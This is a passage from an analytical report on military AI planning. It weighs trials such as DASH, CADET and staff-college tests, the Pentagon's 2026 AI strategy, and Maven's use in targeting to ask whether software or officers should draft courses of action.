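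The DASH-3 figures can also illustrate what happens when a person has to check the machine's work. If people need 19 minutes for each plan and 48% of their plans are viable, they produce about 3.2 plans an hour, of which about 1.5 are viable. If a machine drafts one plan a minute and 97% of its plans are viable, it produces about 58 viable plans an hour, or about 38 times as many.

Suppose a person spends five minutes checking each machine plan and always judges it correctly. That person can check only 12 plans an hour, nearly all of them viable, so the machine's lead drops from 38 times to about 8. Making the software faster no longer helps, because the reviewer can still check only 12 plans an hour.

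It is unclear from the published reports whether the 19 minutes in DASH-3 covers one plan or a set. In DASH-2, people produced three plans in 16 minutes. If people also produced three plans in the 19 minutes of DASH-3, they made about 4.5 viable plans an hour, and the checked machine's lead falls to about 2.6 times.

| Arrangement | Plans an hour | Share viable | Viable plans an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
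| People, 19 minutes for one plan | 3.2 | 48% | 1.5 |
| People, 19 minutes for three plans | 9.5 | 48% | 4.5 |
| Machine, one plan a minute, no checking | 60 | 97% | 58 |
| Machine, five minutes' checking for each plan | 12 | 97% | 12 |

If people need 19 minutes to draft each plan, the machine keeps its lead until a check takes about 38 minutes. If they draft three plans in 19 minutes, the machine loses its lead once a check takes 13 minutes. Checking that a missile has the range to reach its target takes seconds, but checking an operation that combines bombers, jammers, refuelling aircraft and satellites could easily take longer than 13 minutes.

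This comparison favors the human side in one respect, because it leaves human plans unchecked even though more than half of them fail. If the same person drafted for 19 minutes and then checked for five, the rate would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 viable plans an hour. A commander with no time to check anything would also be much safer with a plan that is 97% likely to be viable than with one that is 48% likely. That is a strong argument for using the machine in an emergency, provided its plans are viable as often outside the trial.

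Plans per hour can also make the machine's advantage look more useful than it is. A commander carries out one plan at a time and usually needs only a few good candidates, so most of the 58 would go unread. The extra plans are useful if the situation keeps changing or if they include an idea that nobody on the staff would have had. But a large set of options can be mostly small variations, and the published DASH figures don't measure how different the options were.

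### The trials of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the earlier tasks in a trial called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The software recommended actions against a target, matched each action with weapons or other capabilities, and built full courses of action that included the supporting forces. Six companies and a military team took part, and each run linked tools from three teams. Space Force personnel worked beside the battle managers, and both groups looked for faults in the software's reasoning while developers sat behind them making changes.

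The main published result is one officer's account. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the software they could complete five or six in that time. Ohlund told the news site DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was continuing, and described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions and more options.

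Sochia's figures work out to about ten minutes per tasking, far longer than the software took to draft a course of action in DASH-3. This fits the idea that people's own work limits the pace once software drafts plans almost instantly. DASH-1 also found a roughly sevenfold gain for people using software, far below the 400-fold gain that Breaking Defense calculated for the software in DASH-2. But the tasks differed, and nobody has published how Sochia's crew spent those ten minutes.

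A later DASH trial, held in 2026 under a Space Force leader, compared crews with and without companies' tools. Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools could free operators' attention for other work, but gave no scores. The same laboratory also tests products that are closer to use. In November 2025, battle managers used software from Palantir and other companies to revise missions after sudden changes, such as the closure of an air base. The laboratory's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, said in SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor* that the detailed report on that event was too sensitive to release. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on summaries from the service that ran the trials.

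### What the trials leave for people

The officials involved mostly describe the software as helping battle managers rather than replacing them. In *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that teams of people and machines would outperform either working alone. She may be right, but the published DASH-3 scores can't confirm it because they compare software with people and include no separate score for people who used the software to improve their plans.

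In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund distinguished a human in the loop, who helps create the options, from a human on the loop, who makes some final decisions after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. After MASH, Ohlund compared battle managers to staff officers who prepare options for a general, and said the Air Force wanted computers to do that work. Finney's assurance that a human will always make the final decision is compatible with this, because it keeps a human as reviewer but does not rule out automating the drafting.

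### Whether better drafts would win

The trials support the competitive argument's claim that machines draft plans faster than people and, at least for the best DASH-3 tool, produce a larger share of workable plans. They provide little evidence about how much effort it takes to check the plans, and none of the published scores compares machine drafting with drafting by a person whose plans a machine critiques. An earlier Army test of CADET, a program that filled in the detail of plans officers had sketched, comes closer to testing human drafting with software support.

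The trials also provide almost no evidence that the side with machine-drafted plans would win. The published scores cover speed, the number of options, and whether the plans were valid. A plan can score well on all three and still fail because the enemy has guessed it. Software that always picks the most efficient route for a bomber might make guessing easier, since an opponent with similar software could work out the same route.

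As with the brigade and the missile crew, the value of the saved time also depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. Saving 18 minutes matters little if aircraft need two hours to reach a target, but if they are already in the air and ten minutes away, it could decide whether a moving target escapes. The DASH results are most relevant to such urgent strikes, although the Pentagon's plans for AI agents, including a project called Agent Network, extend to planning whole campaigns.

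The Air Force has started moving towards harder tests. Ohlund said the later 2026 trial focused on game theory, and future trials would continue to give operators ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A direct test of the competitive argument would put two staffs with equal forces against each other for several rounds, with one using machine-drafted plans and the other writing its own plans and having a machine critique them. The Air Force has published no results from such a contest.

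## Army staffs that keep the concept human and automate the detail

The DASH trials compared software with people at writing an entire course of action. The US Army has been testing a different division of labour for much longer, in which an officer supplies the concept and software fills in the detail, so the plan is still human-drafted. These tests matter for the competitive argument because they indicate how much of the gain from automation a force can get while keeping its human drafters.

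### CADET

Work on CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 at the Carnegie Group in Pittsburgh, with Army funding. CADET automated what its developers considered the slowest part of Army planning. The staff normally receives a commander's concept as a sketch on a map and a short statement, for example that one task force will attack along a given route to finish off a particular enemy battalion. A few officers then spend two to eight hours turning this into a synchronisation matrix, a table with time periods across the top and activities such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply down the side. The matrix shows what each unit should do at each stage of the battle.

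*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET did the same work. The officer entered between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, the units, the terrain and an estimate of what the enemy would do. CADET broke these tasks into smaller ones using rules taken from military experts, adding 10 to 20 at a time. After each batch it assigned units and times, chose routes, and estimated casualties, fuel and ammunition, so a late arrival or fuel shortage could affect the next batch. Running on a laptop, CADET produced a plan of up to 500 tasks in about 20 seconds.

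CADET also planned for enemy reactions. For example, when one unit has to pass through another's lines, both are exposed to artillery, so the program checked whether the enemy had guns within range. If so, it added a hypothetical barrage, followed by tasks for locating those guns and firing back. It planned no further than action, reaction and counteraction, because the developers found anything beyond that too uncertain to be worth planning.

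When tasks did not fit together, usually because of their timing, CADET finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. Officers often knew a way round it or chose to accept the risk. In other cases the fault lay in the original sketch, which only they could change. CADET was therefore partly a machine critic as well. The developers had considered game theory methods that would find a strategy on their own, but rejected them partly because they could not easily stick to a strategy the officer had already chosen. As a result, CADET could not devise much of a strategy of its own.

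### The Leavenworth test and the blind test

Officers tried CADET at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in fiscal year 2000, as part of a set of linked planning tools. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part, in two groups of four, according to *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002). (Kott and colleagues later wrote of two teams of eight, but the 2002 report is more detailed and was written closer to the event.) After four hours of training, one group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used the software. The next day they swapped and planned a new operation. Each group had to sketch three courses of action and write a full matrix for the one it liked best.

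The officers using the software changed only 10–15% of the entries in its matrix. Plans from the two methods had roughly the same estimated friendly losses and mission completion times. The software could save several hours, nearly all of them in the detailed step, since entering a sketch into the computer was not necessarily quicker than drawing it by hand. Rasch and colleagues made no statistical claim for a test with so few runs.

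A larger, blind test followed, some time before July 2002. The researchers collected the original sketches for five brigade attacks from recent Army exercises, along with the matrices that staffs had written from them. They ran CADET on the same sketches, and a retired officer edited no more than 2–3% of the entries in each result. To keep the judges from guessing which matrices were CADET's, the researchers prepared each one in two styles, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made, and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's plans. This produced 20 packages. Nine judges, most of them serving colonels, lieutenant colonels or majors, graded four packages each, with a 5 meaning typical Army quality.

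CADET's plans earned a mean grade of 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nine judges each graded four packages, for a total of 36 grades, or about 18 for each side. With so few grades and so much scatter, the test could easily have missed a real difference of a whole point. The result is good evidence that CADET's plans were not far worse than the staffs', but weaker evidence that the two were equal.

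The style of the matrix may have mattered more than its author. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original form, which implies an average of about 4.9 for the same plans after the researchers tidied the spelling and abbreviations. That gap could be chance, but presentation may affect the scores in any trial where judges grade plans on paper.

The difference in effort was much clearer. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, nearly all of it for review and editing, while a staff's plan took about 16, or 40 times as much. The staff figure is an estimate from people familiar with similar exercises, and the CADET figure excludes the time needed to enter the sketch. Elapsed time fell only about tenfold, from three or four hours for a team of four or five officers to a little over 20 minutes for one officer.

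Both sides in the blind test started from the same human sketch, so the grades don't show whether people or software produce better concepts. DASH-3 came closer to measuring that. The grades do suggest that a staff could hand the detail over to software without losing much quality, which raises the question of why staffs didn't do so.

### Why staffs kept planning by hand

CADET's developers stopped work on it in 2002, and it never became a standard tool. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had used it in a program to build a new kind of command post. CADET's ideas also influenced RAID, a later DARPA program on predicting an enemy's moves. RAID produced technology that the Army and Marine Corps adopted.

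DARPA then tried a more ambitious program, Deep Green. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) described it as a way to help commanders prepare options before they needed them. One university institute had a $5.9 million share of the work. The program's manager, Colonel John Surdu, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that an officer would draw a course of action on a screen as if on paper, and the computer would interpret the drawing. A component called Blitzkrieg would simulate where the plan might lead, and another called Crystal Ball would identify which possible futures deserved attention. In this design, the officer still proposed the plan. But DARPA also expected planning staffs to have semi-automated tools for generating courses of action once the technology matured, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*.

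Seven years later, Smith, Sprinkle and colleagues (2015) wrote in *"Fixing" the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* that the Army's planning method had not changed since 1968, and that computers had mostly turned paper products into digital ones. They were promoting their own simulation tool, and knew of no other that did the same job without a significant technical support staff.

Several of the obstacles they described were practical. For over 20 years the Army had no common digital map on which different programs could share a plan, and CADET could save time only if it received the sketch in digital form. Simulations needed separate hardware and trained specialists, both hard to provide in a tent. From 2001 the Army was also fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, where brigades had less use for detailed plans for a single battle. Besides producing a plan, working through the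 manual process also fixes the mission and its possible variations in the minds of the commander and staff, so that they can adapt quickly when the fighting goes differently from the plan.

The tests of CADET offer some support for that last point. Officers at Leavenworth had trouble understanding the matrices the software produced, even though they used the format all the time. This was partly because the matrices were unusually large. Rasch and colleagues also suggested that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but much less well for conveying somebody else's.

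The US Army faced no competitive pressure to speed up its planning in those years, because none of the forces it fought was beating it through faster staff work. A supermarket would soon notice if a rival cut the labour of ordering by a factor of 40, but the Army could forgo a similar saving for more than a decade without any loss it could trace to slow planning. This suggests that a large technical advantage will not displace human planners by itself, at least in an organisation that rarely faces a serious rival.

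It's a weaker guide to the next decade, though. Common digital maps arrived in the years before 2015, and language models can work directly from written orders or recorded speech, which removes much of the trouble of entering a plan. The Army is also focusing again on wars against large, well-equipped forces.

### Language models at the staff colleges

The Army's Command and General Staff College recently compared people with software at mission analysis, in which a staff studies the order from above and works out tasks, constraints, risks and the enemy's likely behaviour. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, reported the comparison in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did the analysis by the standard method, while two others built AI agents to do it. One agent covered all the staff functions and another specialised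 in intelligence. A third combined their results into a mission statement and a timeline, and a fourth turned everything into a briefing.

The fourteen students took about five hours and the pair took two, including one spent setting up the agents, or about 70 person-hours against 4. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding the slides that depended on graphics. The agents could describe terrain and enemy positions accurately in words but could not draw the maps. The briefing also lacked some items, such as risk assessments, because the students' instructions to the agents had not covered them properly.

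These percentages measure resemblance to the human briefing rather than quality, so an agent could lose marks by writing something better. Weist and Kepley found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'. Two human staffs given the same order would not match exactly either, and the trial had no second human staff to show how close they would come. It was also a single trial that its own authors graded. Even with these doubts, the saving in labour is probably real, because it is so large. If two more officers had each spent four hours drawing maps and filling gaps, the total would still have been only 12 person-hours. The lack of maps may not last long, since the agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, well behind the best models of late 2026.

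The trial leaves the choice of concept with people, because mission analysis comes before anyone has drafted a course of action. Software still has some influence over that choice, because the third agent also proposed criteria for later comparing courses of action. A staff that accepts speed rather than surprise as a criterion, for example, has already partly chosen its plan.

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how an earlier experiment at the same college used language models to wargame courses of action. The software's role there was closer to that of a critic.

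Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had more freedom to decide how to use AI. In the 2024–2025 academic year, the college ran five planning exercises and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) is based on surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most in the early stages, especially mission analysis, and less once the group was narrowing its ideas to a plan. When they had questions, they tended to ask each other instead of the software.

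Students also turned to the model more readily outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when he was assigned to plan supply or information in an exercise. In the final and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found that its answers only repeated what they knew. Using the model to fill gaps in a team is sensible, but it means officers relied on it most where they were least able to spot its mistakes.

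Chapa and Cantu blame the low use on a lack of training and an old way of organising teams, rather than on the tool having little to offer. They recommend compulsory checkpoints at which planners compare their work with the model's. If they are right, officers who are free to choose will keep drafting out of habit for some time, and the pressure to change will come from their superiors. Even with these checkpoints, officers would still propose the plans and use the model to critique them.

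### A brigade at Fort Polk

Three captains on the staff of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade wrote the most detailed recent account of AI in a working headquarters, for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It covers a large training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses one third of the time available and leaves the rest to the units below it, so an order that takes 23 hours fits an operation about 69 hours away.

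About twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a complicated defence for 20 minutes, while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and an AI tool turned the transcript into an order in the Army's standard format. The staff had a first draft 30 minutes later. The brigade also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, which helped it send a first warning to its battalions within an hour. Other tools drafted the mission analysis and kept timelines and tables consistent as the plan changed.

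The brigade's executive officer also used AI to critique the plan. He had it generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them to the staff's coordination meeting.

The commander, the plans officer and the operations officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map, without asking AI for any. The captains consider this the most important finding of the exercise, but it was the brigade's choice rather than a finding. The brigade didn't try the alternative, so the exercise cannot show whether software would have produced better or worse concepts.

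The evidence for the time saved is also limited. The captains write that most brigade staffs are significantly slower under the same pressure, but they give no figures for other brigades, and nobody planned the same operations without AI for comparison.

The AI gave units the wrong designations, put phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance) the wrong way round, and invented plausible names for boundaries and other control measures that were not in the original order. Some of its travel-time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these errors could have led soldiers to miss a link-up or fire on their own side, but section chiefs caught them before the orders went out.

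CADET was less prone to such errors because it worked with the units and boundaries that an officer had entered, and calculated travel times along a network of usable terrain. A headquarters could combine the two approaches by using a language model to turn speech into an order and a conventional program to check every name and distance in it. The section chiefs would then have less work, though they would still have to judge whether the order matched what the plans officer meant.

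### Whether the concept stays human

The captains want brigades to write their limits on AI into standing procedures before the pressure of operations tests them. They would prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation (the action that directly accomplishes the mission) or producing anything that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". That last phrase could be read as allowing AI to write the intent as long as a person then approves it, which would keep people only as reviewers. The captains clearly want more than this, because elsewhere in the article they treat deciding the intent as part of command and say that no officer can delegate it to a machine. To keep people proposing the intent, a procedure would have to say that a person writes it first.

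The captains also warn that Russian and Chinese staffs face the same clerical burden, and that the brigade would lose its advantage in tempo if those staffs adopted AI faster or used it better. But the brigade saved time mostly by automating clerical work, and a rival can do the same without having AI write its concepts.

A rival that also automated the concept would save some more time. The captains don't report how long the brigade spent on courses of action, but if it was 6 of the 23 hours and software needed none, the order would take 17 hours. If the battalions still needed their 46 hours, total preparation would fall from 69 hours to 63, about 9%. If they could shorten their own preparation in the same proportion, the total would fall to 51 hours, about a quarter less. A reduction that large could decide which side attacks first, but the estimate is probably too high, because battalions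 also use that time to rehearse and move, which software can't do for them.

The Army is already testing software that drafts the concept. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that the Army's research laboratory has built an experimental system called COA-GPT, intended to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a system under development at West Point that would let commanders explore courses of action during live operations, and reports both benefits and practical constraints from early experiments. The division of labour at Fort Polk is therefore one of several options within the Army.

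Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses COA-GPT to argue that planning needs human judgement and that armies should not rely too heavily on metrics. Software that searches for the best plan needs a way to score plans, such as by ground taken or losses avoided. A commander may want something much harder to score, such as making the enemy's allies doubt that the war is worth fighting. Like Johnson's case for human judgement, this argument is a stronger reason for a person to set the aim of an operation than for a person to draft the scheme for achieving it.

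### Skill

Much of the case for keeping human drafting concerns what happens to people who stop doing it. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) warns that too much automation would weaken the critical thinking of the Pentagon's desk staff and break the chain of human accountability. He also thinks that too little would leave them doing much the same work as their predecessors in 1956. Weist and Kepley acknowledge a similar danger for junior officers who hand over the hard parts of mission analysis. They add that arguments within a staff can expose conflicting priorities that a smooth machine draft would hide.

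They reply that AI takes over routine work and leaves officers more time for creative thinking, provided that people check its output. That is more plausible for an officer who already knows the job than for a lieutenant or captain who has never done the routine work, because doing it may be how officers learn what a realistic plan looks like. The section chiefs at Fort Polk had the training to know roughly what a travel time should be, so they noticed when one was wrong by half an hour. An army that keeps people only as reviewers would still need a way to train them this well.

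Little is known about whether such skills fade, or how fast. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe generative AI's effect on how military staffs think as unexplored, although the Army has been experimenting with the technology for several years. The staff college trials lasted hours, days or at most an academic year, and none followed officers afterwards to see whether they had become better or worse at planning without help.

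Even if the worry is correct, it may justify human drafting in training more than in war. Staffs could write some of their exercise plans by hand and use software for the rest, as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This would take a little time in peacetime and none in battle, so a rival would gain almost nothing by skipping it. But the habit could be hard to keep up if commanders judge staffs by how quickly they produce orders in exercises.

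### Resilience and the size of a headquarters

Software can also fail when a staff needs it. The tools at Fort Polk ran on an unclassified network that nobody was attacking, and the captains advise brigades to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without them. Rasch and colleagues had listed the same worry among general concerns about computer planning aids, citing the common saying that "a map with a hole in it is still a map". Running the software locally solves part of this problem. CADET ran on a laptop, and the captains want models that a headquarters can run on its own hardware. But that hardware can also break or lose power, so someone on the staff still has to be able to write a plan without it.

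In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) extend the argument from machines to people. Several officers who understand the same problem can keep a headquarters going when it loses its network or when a section chief is killed in the middle of a crisis. If the army has used software to cut the staff to the minimum, there may be nobody left to step in.

Richards and Arrington also give the main reason to cut the staff anyway, which is that a smaller one can disperse more easily and gives off fewer of the physical and electronic signs that an enemy uses to find a headquarters. Having enough officers to keep working after losing three is of little use if the staff's size helps an enemy target all of them with a missile. Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and keep most of the part that coordinates it and is responsible for the result.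 They propose that the Pentagon test this in one designated headquarters.

The argument for small staffs is a weaker reason to drop human drafting than it seems, because most of the labour that software saves is in the detail. At Fort Polk three people worked out the concept, and in the blind test of CADET one officer with a laptop replaced four or five. A headquarters could therefore become much smaller and still have a person write the concept for every plan.

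Dispersal can also provide some of the redundancy that a small staff lacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy has a 30% chance of destroying one large headquarters in the first week of a war. If the force instead has two small headquarters in different places, each with an independent 15% chance of destruction, the chance of losing both is about 2%. The chance of losing at least one is still about 28%, so each has to be ready to take over the other's work at short notice. Each would also need its own people who can draft a plan when the software fails, so a dispersed force may need a greater number of capable planners than a concentrated one, even if it needs far fewer officers to fill in the tables.

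## Pressure between the United States and China to plan faster

The US Army could leave CADET unused because none of the enemies it fought was planning faster. Pentagon leaders now tell their forces to expect a race. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out this view in a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argues for speed and sets up ways to press units that lag behind, which is one way competition between countries can put pressure on an individual headquarters.

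### The reasoning of the January memorandum

Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He means two kinds of speed. One is how fast the department puts new software into use, and he wants the latest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release. The other is how fast the forces operate once they have the software, which is also the idea behind hyperwar. Only the second directly affects who drafts plans, since a staff could install a machine critic in a week and still write every plan itself.

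The public text of Hegseth's memorandum contains no evidence about how any rival makes its plans. Hegseth never mentions China in it, and he describes the United States as already ahead of its adversaries. The memorandum's classified annexes might contain such evidence, but Hegseth says only that they outline further AI projects.

He also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want, but he could have meant agreement among the department's offices. On the first reading, he is claiming that a good planning tool delivered late does more harm than a faulty one delivered early.

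Suppose a planning tool needs another six months of tests. If war breaks out in that time, waiting does harm if the tool would have improved the result, and fielding it at once does harm if its faults make the result worse. The probability of war therefore matters much less to the choice than whether the tool is more likely to help or hurt. Tests are meant to show which is more likely, but Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". His alternative is to give software to operators and collect their feedback within days. That could work well for planning tools in peacetime, when a bad plan spoils an exercise but kills nobody. It would work less well for finding rare faults, or faults that appear only when an enemy is trying to cause them.

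### How the strategy reaches a headquarters

Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects" and gave every military department, defence agency and combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world) 30 days to pick at least three follow-on projects of their own. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office measures how quickly the seven reach users and how they affect operational cycle time. It ranks the others by speed and impact, and senior officials receive a monthly report. Whether an AI system keeps its funding will depend largely on figures for how much people use it and what it does for the mission. If an exercise does not use AI meaningfully, the department's director of cost assessment reviews its budget. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

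The rules don't require a headquarters to let software write its plans. An exercise in which officers draft plans and AI critiques them should count as meaningful use of AI, and so should the Fort Polk brigade's method of automating only the detail. The rules are mainly a threat to staffs that use no AI.

But the measures probably favour machine drafting. Cycle time is easy to measure, so the 20 minutes an officer spends on a concept would be counted as delay in every report. A better concept would appear only under "impact", which is hard to measure without a war. A command that wants its planning project to rank well therefore has a reason to automate the concept too, whether or not any foreign army has done so. Hegseth also defines an "AI-first" force as one that redesigns its methods as if today's AI had existed when people first created them, and a planning process designed that way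 might not begin with officers at a map.

The strategy could also weaken some of the protections that army officers have proposed for human drafting. Staffs could keep in practice by planning some exercises entirely by hand, but those exercises would attract a budget review. The captains at Fort Polk wanted standing procedures to stop AI from writing the commander's intent. The Barrier Removal Board could probably waive such procedures because they are not statutes.

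How much pressure the rules create will depend on enforcement, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* identifies as the hardest problem. The analysis supports the strategy because the Pentagon has usually failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it. It recommends pairing each waiver with continuous evaluation, so that moving quickly does not let hidden problems build up and later bring a programme down. Adoption has been fast. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an Uncle Sam-style poster in the Pentagon that reads "I want YOU to use AI", and reports that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, has reached 1.5 million users. That number includes people who use it only to edit emails, so it doesn't indicate how many plans software has drafted.

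### Agent Network

The pace-setting project closest to planning is Agent Network, which Hegseth's memorandum describes as covering everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department is working with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and the named suppliers are Palantir and the smaller company Lumbra.

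According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Like a similar promise from the Air Force's DASH laboratory, this assurance keeps a person as reviewer but leaves open whether any officer will write an option before the agents do. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the agents as human-supervised and listed operational planning among their uses, which also fits a reviewing role for people.

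The department published no test results with the announcement, so "within seconds" describes an aim. In an interview in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, said he had watched agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, which is still far longer than seconds. He worried less about a stupid agent than about a confident one with no log and no person responsible for the decision. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, described great enthusiasm for agents but thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

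### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge is older and deals more directly with large plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead it, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported. Scale AI works on it with Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril. Thunderforge is meant to speed up planning for whole theatres of war, starting with the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

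The best-known result in this area, that AI agents make planning 36% faster, appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that promotes an e-book for military staffs. A summary on the news site *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the figure to independent testing by a "leading defense research organization", in which teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or better quality.

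Neither page names the organisation or the study, or gives the number of teams. The trial at the Army's staff college is not an obvious match, because the time saved there was much larger (60%). Until someone identifies the study, the 36% figure is best treated as Scale AI's own claim.

The sponsored page also broadens the claim from mission analysis, which is only the first stage of planning, to a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes a third of the total time and the other stages take as long as before, cutting it by 36% shortens planning by only 12%. "36% faster" is also ambiguous, since a ten-hour job could take 6.4 hours if the time drops by 36%, or about 7.4 hours if the pace rises by 36%.

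The figure, if correct, is for teams of people assisted by AI agents. It is evidence that software helps human planners, but it doesn't show whether software should replace them. A control group using good conventional software would help show how much of the gain came from the agents.

### Target lists in the Iran campaign

Agent Network builds on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence and operational data on a single display. US forces used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026. The main official account of Maven's part in the campaign is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the testimony that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to Congress on 14 May. Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut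 targeting "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

The two figures probably describe different things. A person can barely read the description of a target in a few seconds, so "seconds" must refer either to a step that software takes alone or to a review that consists of little more than a click. Hours would give people time to coordinate and check the strikes. Stanley did not explain how the department measured either figure.

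The number of targets doesn't show how carefully people checked them. From 28 February to 14 May is 75 days, so 13,000 targets is an average of about 173 a day. Checking each one for an hour would take about 22 people working eight-hour shifts, which a command of that size could easily provide. If 3,000 of the strikes fell in the first three days, checking at the same rate would have taken 125 people on those days. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject.

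Software drafted at least part of the material. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, helped analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets during military operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate targets as well as prioritise them. Even a model that only ranks targets compiled by analysts shapes the plan, because those at the bottom may never get attention, but a model that generates targets also proposes what to attack.

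How the work was divided is much less clear. Stanley did not say how many of the 13,000 targets software proposed and how many analysts found themselves, or how often reviewers rejected the software's suggestions. He also did not credit software with planning the campaign as a whole. People could have decided to attack air defences before missile factories, while software found most of the air defences.

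A congressional hearing on 16 September covered the risks of AI targeting more than the facts of its use. Witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control when AI both recommends targets and shortens the time a person has to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other research bodies. Nobody from the Pentagon testified, so the hearing was unlikely to reveal who had drafted which strikes. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for legislators to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians, in *Questions for Congress* (2026).

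Iran was also a poor test of the race with China because the United States had a far stronger air force than Iran. Stanley described the campaign as proof of AI-enabled warfare and said the question was no longer whether it works, but he did not compare the campaign in his testimony with how it would have gone with slower planning.

### Chinese writing about machine planners

Chinese military writers have for years discussed machine planning as part of "intelligentized" war, meaning war that AI transforms as computers and networks did before. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Of these, 132 referred to intelligentization and 40 dealt with military decisions.

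Some of the writers expected AI to take over planning in phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in the past. Next, the model would follow the commander's guidance to write reconnaissance plans, fire plans and even the entire operational plan, which is machine drafting in the strict sense. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. One argument for expecting the last phase was based on AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and beat an earlier program that had studied human games. If war is similar, an army might eventually need its own AI to defeat an opponent's.

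Other articles in the same newspaper gave reasons to doubt that war is similar. Reconnaissance produces large amounts of unlabelled data, the enemy fakes some of it, and models give unreliable answers to military questions their training did not cover. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concluded that the PLA understands these limits well and is betting on AI anyway, because its theorists expect new forms of war in which many of the old problems will no longer matter. His articles date from 2023, and the doubts about what language models can do are now more out of date than the doubts about deception.

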